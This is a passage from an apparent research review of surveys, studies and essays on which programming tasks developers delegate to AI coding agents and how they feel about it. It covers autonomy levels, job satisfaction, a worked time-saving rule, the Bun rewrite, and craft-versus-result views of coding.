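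Developers in other samples wanted to hand off the same chores. In *Time Warp* (2025), developers asked which of their tasks they would most like to see automated most often named documentation. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 22 participants in a field study most often chose generating tests, and none wanted AI support with the security-critical parts of their job.

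Developers may delegate tests and documentation because they find the work dull, because agents do it well, or both. Huang and colleagues' respondents also found these tasks among the most suitable for agents, so these preferences don't show that boredom is the reason for delegating.

Anthropic's survey comes closer to separating the two. On average, staff said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. One engineer was less likely to use Claude the more exciting a task was. But the question divided work into what they would and would not have enjoyed, so the average also implies that they would have enjoyed more than half of the assisted work. The average is rough, because this question also used 20-point bands. The survey also has no figure for the work staff did without Claude. If 44% of that was unenjoyable too, boredom made no difference to what they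 delegated.

### Value, identity, accountability and demands

A much larger survey asked developers how they regarded each of their tasks. In July 2025, Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *AI Where It Matters*, emailed 8,000 randomly selected developers at Microsoft and analysed 860 valid responses, leaving out 24 people with no experience of AI tools. Respondents rated the tasks in two or three areas of their work on four qualities:

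- *Value* is how much the task matters to the project or to the developer's own goals.
- *Identity* is how well it fits her interests and her idea of herself as a professional.
- *Accountability* is how far she feels responsible for the outcome and expects blame if it goes wrong.
- *Demands* are the mental effort it takes.

They also rated how open they were to AI support for each task and how often they used AI for it. Choudhuri and colleagues then estimated how each quality related to these two answers while holding the other three, and the developer's experience, constant:

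| Quality of the task | Openness to AI support | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Identity | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Accountability | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Demands | +0.12 | +0.09 |

The numbers are in standard deviations, so a developer who identifies with a task one standard deviation more strongly than another is on average 0.09 standard deviations less open to AI support for it. These relationships are weak. Choudhuri and colleagues call several of them "medium", but they use cut-offs that Cohen proposed for a different statistic. By the usual convention for *d*, even the strongest of the eight, at 0.21, is small. A developer's experience with AI tools predicted her use of them far better (+0.41). The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show that a task's qualities cause people to want or avoid AI.

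Developers were less open to AI for the tasks they identified with, but they used it more for those tasks. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that people guard their ownership of such tasks while using AI to get better at them. But developers probably spend more time on these tasks, so they may simply have more occasions to use AI for them. The analysis doesn't adjust for time spent on each task, so it can't rule this out.

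Documentation is an example of how identifying with a task can matter separately from finding it valuable or demanding. Of the developers who rated it, 85% considered it valuable and 79% found it demanding, slightly more than the 77% who found coding demanding. But only 31% identified with it, the lowest share of all 20 tasks, compared with 97% for coding, and developers seem glad to hand it over.

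Coding ranked first for value, identity and accountability, but it was also among the tasks where developers already used AI heavily and wanted better support. They reconciled the two by splitting coding between themselves and AI. One wanted AI to produce the routine code and test cases "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write". Another asked for AI to "leave me to do the fun" parts. Some kept more for themselves, including one who did not want AI to write code at all because "that's the part I enjoy".

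For other tasks, developers' objections to delegating had little to do with code. Many wanted mentoring to stay between people, and they wanted to handle clients themselves because that work depends on trust. They objected to delegating system design both because they identified with it strongly (91%) and because they thought AI lacked the knowledge to do it well.

### How much authority developers give the AI

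*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) examined the difference between wanting AI's help with a task and letting it decide the outcome, using written answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI. These appear to be the same respondents as in the July 2025 survey, since the number of people emailed, the number of replies and the exclusions for poor-quality answers all match, so this second analysis doesn't independently confirm the first.

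The researchers sorted 1,535 statements about particular tasks by the highest level of autonomy the writer would accept. The fault in the online shop can illustrate the five levels:

| Level | What happens to the empty last page |
|---|---|
| 1. No AI | The developer finds and fixes the fault herself |
| 2. Suggestions | The AI points to the faulty line, and she changes it |
| 3. Approval | The AI changes the line, but she must approve the change before it takes effect |
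| 4. Veto | The AI makes the change and puts it into effect unless she stops it |
| 5. Full automation | The AI handles the fault without her |

The median was level 3, and 74% of the statements were at or below it. The median was level 2 for design and for work with people. Developers accepted the most autonomy in testing, security and other quality work, perhaps because checking is already part of those tasks.

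Of the four qualities, only identity predicted the overall level developers accepted, with stronger identity predicting a lower level. Choudhuri and colleagues also looked separately at the two steps that change the developer's role most. At the step from suggestions to approval, where the AI begins to produce the work, an increase of one standard deviation in accountability reduced the odds of acceptance by 18%. At the step from approval to veto, where the developer no longer has to sign off, the same increase in identity reduced the odds by 22%, while the same increase in demands raised them by 20%. Developers accepted level 4 or 5 in about 26% of all statements. From that baseline, the increase in identity would lower the share to roughly 22%, and the increase in demands would raise it to about 30%.

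Accountability was associated with more openness to AI in the first analysis, but with less willingness to let AI do the work in this one. These findings could both hold if developers who expect to answer for a result want AI to look for mistakes without taking over. One respondent welcomed AI feedback on the design work they were accountable for, but did not want AI to "handle" any of it.

The levels are less certain than the percentages make them look. Three language models assigned them using fixed rules, and two researchers who checked the answers of 67 participants agreed closely with the result. But a short answer may not mention all the checking its writer had in mind. The survey also asked what role people wanted AI to play over the next one to three years, so some answers describe hopes for future tools.

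In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the same survey. They describe "bounded delegation", in which developers want AI to take over the work surrounding their craft but "never the craft itself". Developers set this limit even for tasks they thought AI could do, so the researchers expect that better models alone won't change it.

The survey supports the claim that identifying with a task makes developers somewhat more reluctant to give up control of it, but it doesn't show that they never will. In 16% of the classified statements, developers accepted full automation. One thought AI should take over development in general. Another wrote, "As much as I love coding, there is simply too much work" to keep doing it alone. To find out whether this reluctance lasts, researchers would have to ask the same people again after they have used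 better tools.

### Who should do what in 2026

The newest survey on this division of labour comes from the Freie Universität Berlin. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, first studied what four well-known programmers had written in 2025 about working with agents. In August and September 2026 they then asked 242 people who should do each of 19 tasks, on a scale from 1 (the human alone) to 5 (the agent alone). Of these, 171 used coding agents at least monthly and 69 did not. The averages for eight of the tasks show a steady slope:

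| Task | Agent users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what counts as acceptable use of AI | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 1.71 | 1.30 |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 1.88 | 1.44 |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 2.75 | 1.85 |
| Reviewing a change for problems | 3.01 | 2.54 |
| Splitting work into pieces a human can review | 3.21 | 2.35 |
| Implementing a change and checking it with tests | 3.72 | 2.41 |
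| Building throwaway prototypes | 4.17 | 2.92 |

Agent users gave most of the implementation to the agent but kept the decisions about what to build and whether to release it. Non-users ranked the tasks for delegation in much the same order but wanted people to do more of each. It's unclear whether using agents makes people more willing to delegate or whether people who are already willing to delegate are more likely to start using agents. Both groups agreed almost unanimously that developers must be held accountable for their agents' mistakes.

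In the 2025 writings, the human judged which information mattered and split up the work. A year later, agent users on average said that humans and agents should share both tasks, which Ververs and colleagues attribute to better agents. The comparison is loose because the 2025 writings come from four experts describing what they did, while the survey asked different people who *should* do each task. The survey also had no defined population. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and their own networks, and 63% of respondents who named a country worked in Germany. Respondents in Germany and elsewhere gave similar answers, which makes a large national bias unlikely but doesn't show how typical either group is.

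Respondents also chose between handing a task over and working through it with the agent. For a familiar task whose result was easy to check, 34% of agent users leaned towards working together, compared with 78% for an unfamiliar task where mistakes would be hard to see. This helps to explain why Anthropic's engineers were divided about unfamiliar work. They could hand over simple tasks, but needed to stay involved enough in subtle ones to learn what a mistake would look like.

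When respondents described in their own words how they would like to work with an agent, most gave engineering reasons such as speed, clear requirements or unreliable tools. Only 14 of the 154 answers contained a purely personal preference, and these preferences conflicted. One respondent saw software as a craft and wondered what value was left in "only defining some tasks". Another, after nearly 30 years of coding, wrote, "I never want to write a single line again." The low count may understate how much enjoyment matters, because the question came straight after a list of tasks and two practical scenarios, which may have led people to answer in practical terms. Identity did play a part in the Microsoft survey, which asked directly how developers related to each task.

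### A boundary that moves

Practice changed quickly in Anthropic's transcripts between February and August 2025. The average length of a session's longest run of tool calls (actions such as editing a file or running a command) without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 calls. Human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session. Building new features grew from 14.3% to 36.9% of use, and designing or planning code grew from 1.0% to 9.9%.

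These figures are shares of use, so they don't show that staff built more features in total. Claude Code launched publicly in February 2025, so some of the change may come from staff learning what a new tool was good for. A longer run of actions also doesn't prove that people checked less, since they may have read everything at the end.

Still, the rise in the use of agents for new features is striking, because this was the activity that the 481 programmers had enjoyed most and were least willing to delegate. By August 2025, it was one of the most common uses of an agent at Anthropic. The two groups are very different, and Anthropic's staff are not typical, but the rise shows that developers can soon come to delegate work they prefer to do themselves. One engineer compared the process to using Google Maps, at first only on unknown routes and eventually for the daily commute.

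In JetBrains' 2026 survey, 22% of developers left more than 80% of their code to agents, which suggests that the change went well beyond Anthropic. That figure is consistent with the low estimates of what staff could "fully delegate", because a developer may let an agent write nearly all of her code and still decide what it should do and check every change.

### A worked example of the decision

The practical criteria can be combined into a simple rule. The rule and all the numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A developer saves time by delegating a task if

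$$t_{\text{prompt}} + t_{\text{check}} + p_{\text{fail}} \times t_{\text{repair}} < t_{\text{self}}$$

Here $t_{\text{prompt}}$ is the time she spends explaining the task, $t_{\text{check}}$ the time spent checking the result, $p_{\text{fail}}$ the chance that the result is wrong, $t_{\text{repair}}$ the time needed to fix a wrong result, and $t_{\text{self}}$ the time she would need to do the task herself.

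Suppose she has two tasks in the online shop. The easy one is to write tests for the page count, and the hard one is to fix a bug that lets two customers both buy the last item in stock when they order at the same moment.

| | Page-count tests | Last item in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 5 min | 30 min |
| Checking | 10 min | 70 min |
| Chance of failure | 10% | 50% |
| Repair after a failure | 30 min | 200 min |
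| Expected time with the agent | 5 + 10 + 3 = 18 min | 30 + 70 + 100 = 200 min |
| Doing it herself | 45 min | 180 min |

She should delegate the tests and fix the stock problem herself. Delegating the stock problem would be faster only if the agent's chance of failure fell from 50% to below 40%. At 25%, the expected time would drop to 150 minutes. But even an agent that never failed would save her only 80 minutes if she still spent 100 on explaining and checking.

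This explains most of what Anthropic's engineers described. Work that is easy to verify is quick to check, and faults in throwaway code take little effort to fix. For a ten-minute job, writing the prompt can take up all the time that delegating would save.

Skipping the check on the stock problem would save another 70 minutes if there were no fault. But if customers found a fault before she did, the repair might take 600 minutes instead of 200, because she would also have to sort out orders for goods the shop didn't have. At a failure rate of 50%, the expected time would rise to 330 minutes. Higher stakes likewise make delegation less attractive, because failures do more harm.

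The rule also depends on estimates that people are bad at making. If she believed the failure rate was 25% when it was really 50%, she would delegate the stock problem and lose 20 minutes on average. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers misjudged whether AI was saving them time. The rule also leaves out the time she spends waiting for the agent. That time isn't lost if she can use it, but the people in the study of "micro-waits" often couldn't.

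The rule leaves out enjoyment, which could change either decision. She might prefer to spend 180 minutes on an absorbing problem rather than 150 minutes explaining and checking, and she might hand over the tests even if that saved no time. The rule also leaves out learning. Solving the stock problem herself would teach her how the shop handles orders, which could save her time on the next fault. Some of Anthropic's staff occasionally worked without Claude to keep in practice, even when they knew it could do the job.

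Of the reasons developers keep work for themselves, responsibility is the hardest to measure in time. A Microsoft developer would not fully delegate the final review of code because "my approval puts my name on it". If a shop's program leaked customers' addresses, the harm would go far beyond the hours needed to fix the program. A developer might therefore refuse to delegate such work even when delegating it would be expected to save time. All eight people who mentioned high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks to Huang and colleagues refused to delegate them.

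### Near-total delegation: the rewrite of Bun

Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes converting its roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude did the conversion in 11 days while one engineer supervised.

Sumner still made the decision to rewrite Bun, because he was tired of "going to sleep worrying about crashes". Willison (2026), one of the four programmers whose writing the Berlin researchers had studied, calls the project an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". He mentions trial runs, workflows for the agents, and adversarial review, in which a reviewer deliberately looks for faults. Sumner's role had shifted from writing the code to choosing the goal and organising and supervising the process. These tasks lie near the human end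 of the scale in Ververs and colleagues' survey.

The project suited an agent unusually well. Converting half a million lines by hand would take so long that using an agent could save time even after many hours of prompting and checking. The old program also showed what the new one had to do, and the developers could compare the two. The success of this rewrite doesn't show that developers could delegate the design of a new product in the same way, because they would have no existing program to work from.

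Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite, so he was neither a neutral observer nor an ordinary customer. Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. On 19 July 2026, Willison reported finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

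Bun itself began as a conversion in 2021, when Sumner ported part of another program line by line from the language Go to Zig, which he was just starting to use. Five years later he gave this kind of line-by-line work to Claude.

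## Whether developers like the tools and the work done with them

Developers who delegate most of their code to AI do not necessarily like the tools, enjoy the work more or feel more satisfied with their jobs. Many surveys have measured developers' opinions of the tools, but there is much less evidence on whether developers enjoy their tasks more with AI. Stack Overflow's figures on job satisfaction don't show whether AI affects it.

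### Opinions of the tools since 2023

Stack Overflow asks its respondents every year how favourably they view using AI tools in their work.

| Year | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77% | – |
| 2024 | 72% | 6% |
| 2025 | 60% | 20% |
| 2026 | 62% | 22% |

The 2023 figure comes from Uspenski's *80% of developers are unhappy*, and the next two come from Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). Opinion appears to have become much less favorable in 2025 and then recovered a little, though the group of people answering also seems to have changed.

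In 2025, nearly everyone who told Stack Overflow whether they used AI also gave an opinion of it, including the 16% who neither used it nor planned to. The year before, 24% neither used it nor planned to, yet only 6% of the opinions were unfavourable. People who have decided against a tool seldom think well of it, so many of them probably didn't answer the 2024 question. If the 2024 figure covers only people who used AI or planned to, the matching figure for 2025 could be as high as

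$$\frac{59.7\%}{83.8\%} \approx 71\%$$

If only users and likely users held a favourable view of the tools, opinion in that group hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

The small recovery in 2026 is doubtful for a similar reason. Only 0.5% of respondents to that year's trust question chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools", which suggests that few non-users reached the AI questions. If so, 62% could even be a fall among users. The share with a "very favorable" view rose from 23% to 32%, but Stack Overflow had also reworded the next most positive answer from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable". Some people who chose "favorable" in 2025 may have found "somewhat" too weak and chosen "very favorable" instead.

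The safest reading is that a clear majority of respondents liked the tools in every year and about a fifth disliked them in 2025 and 2026. The size of the change between those years is uncertain.

Trust fell similarly. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that the share of respondents who distrusted the accuracy of AI output rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025. Stack Overflow also reports adding a neutral answer in 2025. This should attract people from both sides, so it could help explain a fall in trust but not the rise in distrust. A larger share of non-users could explain that rise. The answers changed again in 2026, so the results can't be compared with those of earlier years. In 2026, 12% did not trust AI for most work tasks, and 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

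Developers can like a tool without trusting it. In the 2025 Stack Overflow Developer Survey, 66% of respondents said they had been frustrated by AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". Developers who check all the output anyway may still be glad to have a nearly correct draft to start from.

### Satisfied without saving much time

GitHub's early surveys of Copilot users, which reported on satisfaction and staying "in the flow", are now mainly of historical interest. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and more independent survey of 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon (the paper also gives the number as 2,898). The developers rated their satisfaction with Copilot and estimated how much time it saved them each week.

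Of these developers, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but around 60% thought that Copilot saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so differences in estimated time savings account for only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied although they estimated saving half an hour a week at most, while over 100 estimated saving more than two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied.

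In interviews with 11 employees, several said they felt more self-sufficient with Copilot, and one compared it to a friend. Before Copilot, they got help by "poking people individually" and searching the web. Avoiding an awkward request to a busy colleague may make the day more pleasant even if it saves only five minutes.

Both answers are self-reports, and people estimate time savings badly, which would weaken the correlation. The 86% is probably too high for developers in general. About 8,000 engineers took the company's wider survey, and each decided whether the Copilot questions applied to them. Someone who had tried Copilot and given up could easily have skipped those questions.

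### Do developers enjoy their tasks more?

Satisfaction with Copilot is a judgment of a product. For *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, researchers asked 22 developers at the software company SAP more directly about their work. Before the study began, the developers rated their agreement with statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

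| Statement about AI | Average |
|---|---|
| Helps with monotonous tasks | 4.50 |
| Increases my productivity | 4.32 |
| Makes my work less strenuous | 4.05 |
| Helps even with tasks I enjoy | 3.64 |
| Improves the quality of my work | 3.59 |
| Helps with creative tasks | 3.29 |
| Makes me feel more fulfilled in my work | 2.91 |

All 22 participants agreed that AI helped with monotonous tasks, but ten disagreed that it made their work more fulfilling, the most disagreement with any statement. Yet 16 were satisfied or very satisfied with the tools, and none were dissatisfied.

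The researchers suggest that AI may be automating parts of the job that developers enjoy, such as writing code. That is possible, but an average of 2.91 is nearly neutral. It shows that these people didn't generally credit AI with making them more fulfilled, which is different from AI making them less fulfilled. A tool that removes chores could leave fulfilment unchanged. The researchers also cite a questionnaire study by Ngwenyama and colleagues, which found that Copilot did add to developers' sense of flourishing at work. The SAP sample was only 22 people, and the studies could disagree because of their samples or their questions.

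The study then followed the developers for four days. On the first and last days, they did six set tasks, including coding, debugging and writing documentation. Half had no Copilot in the first session, and all had it in the last. Copilot ran on GPT-4o by default. On the days in between, the developers did their normal work with any tool they liked and rated each task as they went.

On the set tasks, participants felt less burdened when they used either code suggestions or chat than when they used neither, but using both on the same task removed the benefit. In their normal work, by contrast, they rated development tasks as more mentally demanding when they used AI (4.72 against 4.14, *d* = 0.34), and their productivity ratings were not significantly higher.

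The researchers attribute the extra load to the effort of dealing with the tool and checking its output. Another explanation is that developers turned to AI for harder tasks. The researchers think this unlikely because participants said they used AI for monotonous work. But participants also often used it for debugging, which can be difficult, so this explanation remains possible. Demanding work is also not necessarily unpleasant. In this study, developers felt most productive in the kinds of work they found most demanding.

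After the four days, 12 of the 22 said the study had affected how they viewed AI. These 12 had used AI less beforehand than the others, but did not differ significantly in work experience. Seven of them explained the change, mostly by saying that they found the tools useful or planned to use them more. Only one mentioned enjoyment, and it was of being free of a chore: "how much I enjoy no longer writing my own comments and unit tests". The researchers report no second rating of fulfilment, so it is unclear whether using AI more changed it.

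Opinions can also improve over a longer period. *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* compared scores for the 11 people who answered both of its surveys, a year apart. On a five-point scale, their scores for positive experiences with AI rose by an average of 0.5 at work and 0.4 in private programming. Their scores for negative experiences hardly changed. The positive scores at work covered benefits such as efficiency, code quality and teamwork, so they reflect opinions of the tool more than enjoyment of programming. The tools also improved during that year.

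### Refusing to work without AI

Choices can reveal preferences that ratings miss, since choosing one thing usually means giving up another. METR observed such choices by accident. In August 2025 it began a follow-up to its first trial, this time with 57 open-source developers, ten of whom had taken part before. The developers again proposed their own tasks, and METR again randomized whether they could use AI for each one.

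This time METR had trouble finding and keeping participants. More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

These refusals made METR's estimate of speed unreliable, because the missing tasks were probably those on which developers expected AI to help most. They are still good evidence that many of these developers preferred to work with AI, though the reason is harder to determine.

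*Enjoyment* was clearly part of it for some. One developer from the first trial felt "torn" about returning because "I really like using AI!"

METR thinks *speed* is the main reason. Another developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR paid by the hour, so doing such a task by hand would have earned the developer $1,000 instead of $100. Turning that down suggests a strong wish to avoid 18 hours of unnecessary work. But those hours would also have been tedious, so speed and enjoyment are hard to separate here. This explanation depends on how much faster developers expected to be with AI, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be.

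*Habit* may also contribute. A third developer compared working "the old fashioned way" to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Speed explains the comparison as well as habit does, since a car is usually faster. If habit were the main reason, developers' reluctance to work without AI should fade after a few weeks without it. METR's experiment was not designed to test this.

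METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which complicates all of these interpretations. Some developers would have declined at that rate whatever the rules. But the rate was the same with and without AI, so the cut alone doesn't explain why developers objected specifically to working without it. The cut probably made existing objections more decisive, since a developer who mildly disliked working without AI might have put up with it for $150 but not for $50.

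The refusals therefore don't show how strong the preference was, or how much it had grown since the first trial. A better measure would be the extra pay developers demand to give up AI on tasks where they expect it to save no time, because speed could not explain a high figure.

### Satisfaction with the job

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 22% of respondents were happy at work, 33% were unhappy, and 45% described themselves as "complacent". Stack Overflow reports that fewer people were happy than the year before and more were unhappy. It labels the result "Job satisfaction + AI" but doesn't compare people who use AI with people who don't.

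The figures over time don't show a clear effect either. Uspenski reports that 80% of respondents were unhappy in 2024. If that includes those who were complacent, as it presumably does, the comparable figure for 2026 is 78%. Job satisfaction was therefore about the same in both years, although far more developers were using AI by 2026. Layoffs, the job market, changes in who responded, and opposite effects on different people could each have hidden an effect of AI.

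There is some evidence of such a split. For *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) surveyed people across the technology industry, not just developers. They describe "a tale of two workforces", in which one half feels more capable and confident because of AI and the other half feels less sure of its value and of whether it still has a place.

The half people belonged to predicted how they felt about their careers, but this doesn't show that AI improved some careers and damaged others. Someone with a secure job and a supportive manager has good reasons to feel positive about her career and to see AI as an opportunity, while someone who expects to be laid off may see the same tool as a threat.

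### Differences by experience and personality

Developers' opinions of AI tools vary little with experience. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 63% of developers with up to ten years of work experience viewed the tools favourably, compared with 60% of those with more. The more experienced group was slightly more likely to distrust AI's accuracy (47%, compared with 43% of those in their first five years).

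People still learning to code were the least enthusiastic, with 53% holding a favourable view and 26% an unfavourable one. Stack Overflow thinks they were running into wrong, incomplete or confusing answers. That explanation is reasonable, because beginners have trouble telling such answers from good ones, but the survey doesn't test it.

The two-wave study looked instead at personality, using the Big Five, a standard model of five traits that include extraversion (being sociable and energetic). In the first wave, developers who scored one point higher on extraversion, on a five-point scale, rated their private use of AI 0.34 points higher on average. A year later the difference was 0.46 points.

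More agreeable developers reported more negative experiences at work in the first wave, but more positive experiences in the second. The first result disappeared when the researchers looked only at the 11 people who stayed in the study, so it may have depended on who dropped out.

Even the more consistent result for extraversion is fragile. In the first wave, the researchers estimated 25 relationships between traits and experiences and found two significant results, when chance alone would produce about one at the usual threshold. The second wave isn't independent confirmation, because its 11 participants had also been in the first. The researchers call the study exploratory. They also reviewed twelve studies of personality and AI tools outside software development. Two linked extraversion to finding the tools easy to use, but results on other attitudes were mixed. This evidence doesn't justify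 predicting a particular developer's opinion from a personality test.

### Pressure, fear and who answers

Developers who use AI every day don't necessarily like it. In a 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 71% of daily users had a positive view of AI. Some of the other 29% may use it because they find it useful, and others may have little choice.

Employers can add to the pressure. Scientific American describes a report by the company Multitudes, which found that engineers using AI worked more outside normal hours. Multitudes' founder, Lauren Peate, says that people "were feeling additional pressure to get more work done". The report doesn't prove that AI caused the change. But where managers expect AI to raise output, a developer may rate the tool lower because she resents the targets that came with it. She may also rate it higher if she thinks her manager will see her answer. BNY Mellon's survey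 was anonymous, which makes this less likely.

Fear of losing their jobs could likewise push developers' answers in either direction, since it gives them a reason to dislike AI and a reason to embrace it. In 2026, 79% of the respondents whom Stack Overflow asked about learning wanted to improve their AI skills. Stack Overflow puts this down to people being told to "get onboard or get left behind". Wanting to learn a tool for that reason is different from enjoying it. Questions about satisfaction with a tool also capture little of what people fear it will do to them later. At SAP, no participants were dissatisfied with the tools, but losing their jobs to automation and losing their skills were among their most common worries about AI.

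Survey results also depend on who answers. Surveys of current users, like BNY Mellon's, tend to miss people who gave up on the tools, which makes opinion look more favourable to AI. Stack Overflow's survey may be biased the other way. As Our World in Data notes, frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey, and 64% of the people Stack Overflow asked in 2026 were visiting less often for simple questions. Developers who now take all their questions to an AI may never see the invitation. These opposite biases could partly explain why 86% of BNY Mellon's developers were satisfied with Copilot while only 62% of Stack Overflow's respondents viewed AI favourably. The questions also differed, which could explain some of the gap, since the first was about a product that people already used and the second was about AI tools in general.

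## Craft, identity and meaning in developers' own words

Developers react to the same tool in opposite ways, and an average satisfaction score combines their reactions. In Anthropic's 2025 staff interviews, one engineer found that prompting Claude all day was "not very fun or fulfilling" and would rather have put on some music and written the code personally. Another had expected to feel scared or bored by then but was excited. This engineer had always thought the enjoyable part was writing code, but found that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code". A third, who had been programming for 25 years, called the change "the end of an era" because feeling competent at programming was "a core part of my professional satisfaction".

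These people had the same employer and used the same tool, so their reactions probably differed because they wanted different things from the work. Anthropic suggests the reaction depends on which aspects of software engineering a person finds most meaningful. It doesn't report how many people felt each way. It interviewed the first people who responded, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

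### The act or the result

In *Grief and the AI Split*, Orchard (2026) theorizes that there are two kinds of developer. "Craft-lovers" value writing code, while "make-it-go people" value what the program does. Before AI, nobody could tell them apart because both had to write code by hand. Now they can choose whether to let a machine write it, and their choice shows which of the two they value.

A craft-lover enjoys working out why the online shop's 20 products produce three pages, the last one empty, and replacing the clumsy formula with a neat one. A make-it-go person enjoys seeing the shop work. If an agent fixes the bug, the craft-lover loses that pleasure, while the make-it-go person gets to see the shop working sooner.

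Orchard, a web developer for over three decades, counts himself among the "make-it-go" people. He learned to program in BASIC at seven because he wanted to make things happen on a screen. He had feared that AI would end the puzzle-solving, but found that the puzzles are now in designing the whole program and directing the assistant. He doesn't miss writing code, but he grieves too, for the open web and for a career that feels less secure.

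The theory fits the earlier survey of 481 programmers, in which people who enjoyed an activity more were less willing to delegate it. But it can easily become circular. If the only evidence that someone is a craft-lover is that agents make her sad, calling her one doesn't explain the sadness. A fair test would be to ask developers what they value before they start using agents and check later who is happier.

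Even that test could mislead, because people may not know what they value. The Anthropic engineer who turned out to enjoy the results would have told a researcher beforehand that the pleasure was in writing code, and the theory would then have wrongly predicted disappointment.

### Enthusiasm and loss in signed essays

Essays by working programmers give more detail than a survey can, and some of the authors are hard to place in either camp.

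Thomas Ptacek's *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (June 2025) is a combative defence of AI. In a passage reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Thomas Ptacek* (2025), he argues that most code in most projects is tedious and that LLMs can write much of it. He is especially pleased that LLMs, which he calls "immune to inertia", can help with the projects that programmers dream of but never begin because the bookkeeping, web searches and incompatible libraries put them off. Anthropic's staff similarly estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they used Claude for. On such projects, AI adds enjoyable results without taking away any enjoyable coding, since the developers would never have written the code themselves.

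In *A Year Of Vibes* (2025), Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, describes a bigger change in daily habits. He used to do most of his work in the editor Cursor. By June 2025 he mostly used Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off", and was surprised that he preferred leading a virtual programmer. He also left his employer and started a company that year, so some of his enthusiasm may come from the new job, which changed what he was building as well as how he built it.

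In *We mourn our craft*, Nolan Lawson (2026) speaks for people who feel a loss. He compares the programmer's new role to that of an airport security officer, checking AI-written code for anything dangerous. He expects to miss shaping code by hand, hunting a bug at two in the morning, and the pride of saying "I made this". Yet he thinks the tools work, which he calls the worst fact about them. He uses them himself, and has AI reviewers check code written by other AI.

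A month later, Lawson (2026) described in *The diminished art of coding* how this had changed his work. He used to admire the elegance of a colleague's code, or see at once how a junior developer could improve. When he reviews AI-written code, his mind wanders to the plan behind it. He no longer corrects details such as function names, partly because an agent will probably undo his corrections the next time it reworks the code. He now thinks more about architecture, monitoring and testing, and compares himself to a carpenter who draws up plans for a furniture factory. He still writes his blog without AI because he wants to keep "some part of my brain that the agents don't have access to".

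Lawson writes that for most of his career he believed code was both an art and a means to an end. Writing code by hand gave him both the art and the result, but agents give him only the result, so he can find them effective and still be sad.

### A craftsman who delegates

Mitchell Hashimoto is even harder to explain with Orchard's theory. He co-founded the software company HashiCorp and now develops Ghostty, a terminal program. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) calls himself a "software craftsman" who builds things "for the love of the game", but he would not go back to working without agents.

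He started as a sceptic, and his first sessions with Claude Code did not impress him. He then forced himself to do his work twice, first by hand and then by getting an agent to produce an equally good result without showing it his own. He found this "excruciating", but it taught him which tasks an agent could handle. Next, he began using the last half hour of the day to start agents on research, rough experiments and sorting bug reports. In the morning he picked the problems an agent would almost certainly solve and let it work through them one at a time.

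While the agent works, Hashimoto programs by hand. He turns off its notifications so he decides when to check it. He runs only one agent, and in February 2026 he estimated that it was active for 10% to 20% of a normal working day. He most liked being able to spend his own coding and thinking on "tasks I really loved" while the other tasks still got done.

Hashimoto loves the craft and benefits from the tool because he chooses which tasks to delegate. How a developer feels about an agent may therefore depend on which part of her work it takes over, as well as on what kind of person she is. Hashimoto works on his own projects, which gives him unusual freedom to choose. An employee whose manager expects her to delegate the interesting tasks too can't do the same, even if she shares his tastes.

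Some developers who use agents heavily still hold high standards. According to Ververs and colleagues, Simon Willison considers it rude and a dereliction of duty to send other people untested AI code, and Hashimoto urges developers never to ship AI-written code without a thorough manual review. Willison (2025) also quotes Ptacek's reminder that programmers have always been responsible for the code they merge. All three keep the part of the craft that involves making sure code is good enough to approve.

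Another problem for the theory is that writing code by hand can improve the result. Thorsten Ball works at Amp, which makes a coding agent, so he has a commercial reason to recommend delegation. Yet he argues that writing code by hand is one way to find out what a new program should do. A developer typing a line that allows for a list of connected clients may stop to ask whether the program needs more than one. An agent would pick an answer without telling her there was a question. Even someone who cares only about the result would therefore have a reason to write such code herself.

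### What the essays can show

Age is a simpler explanation for some of the mourning, though not all of it. Lawson addressed his essay to readers in their forties. Manton Reece (2026), in *Coding nostalgia*, replied that he fondly remembers coding late into the night, but that his nostalgia is for being young. If he could go back, he would write less code and spend more time with his children. But a 23-year-old who programs as a hobby commented under Lawson's essay that a robot would never replace their relationship with their projects.

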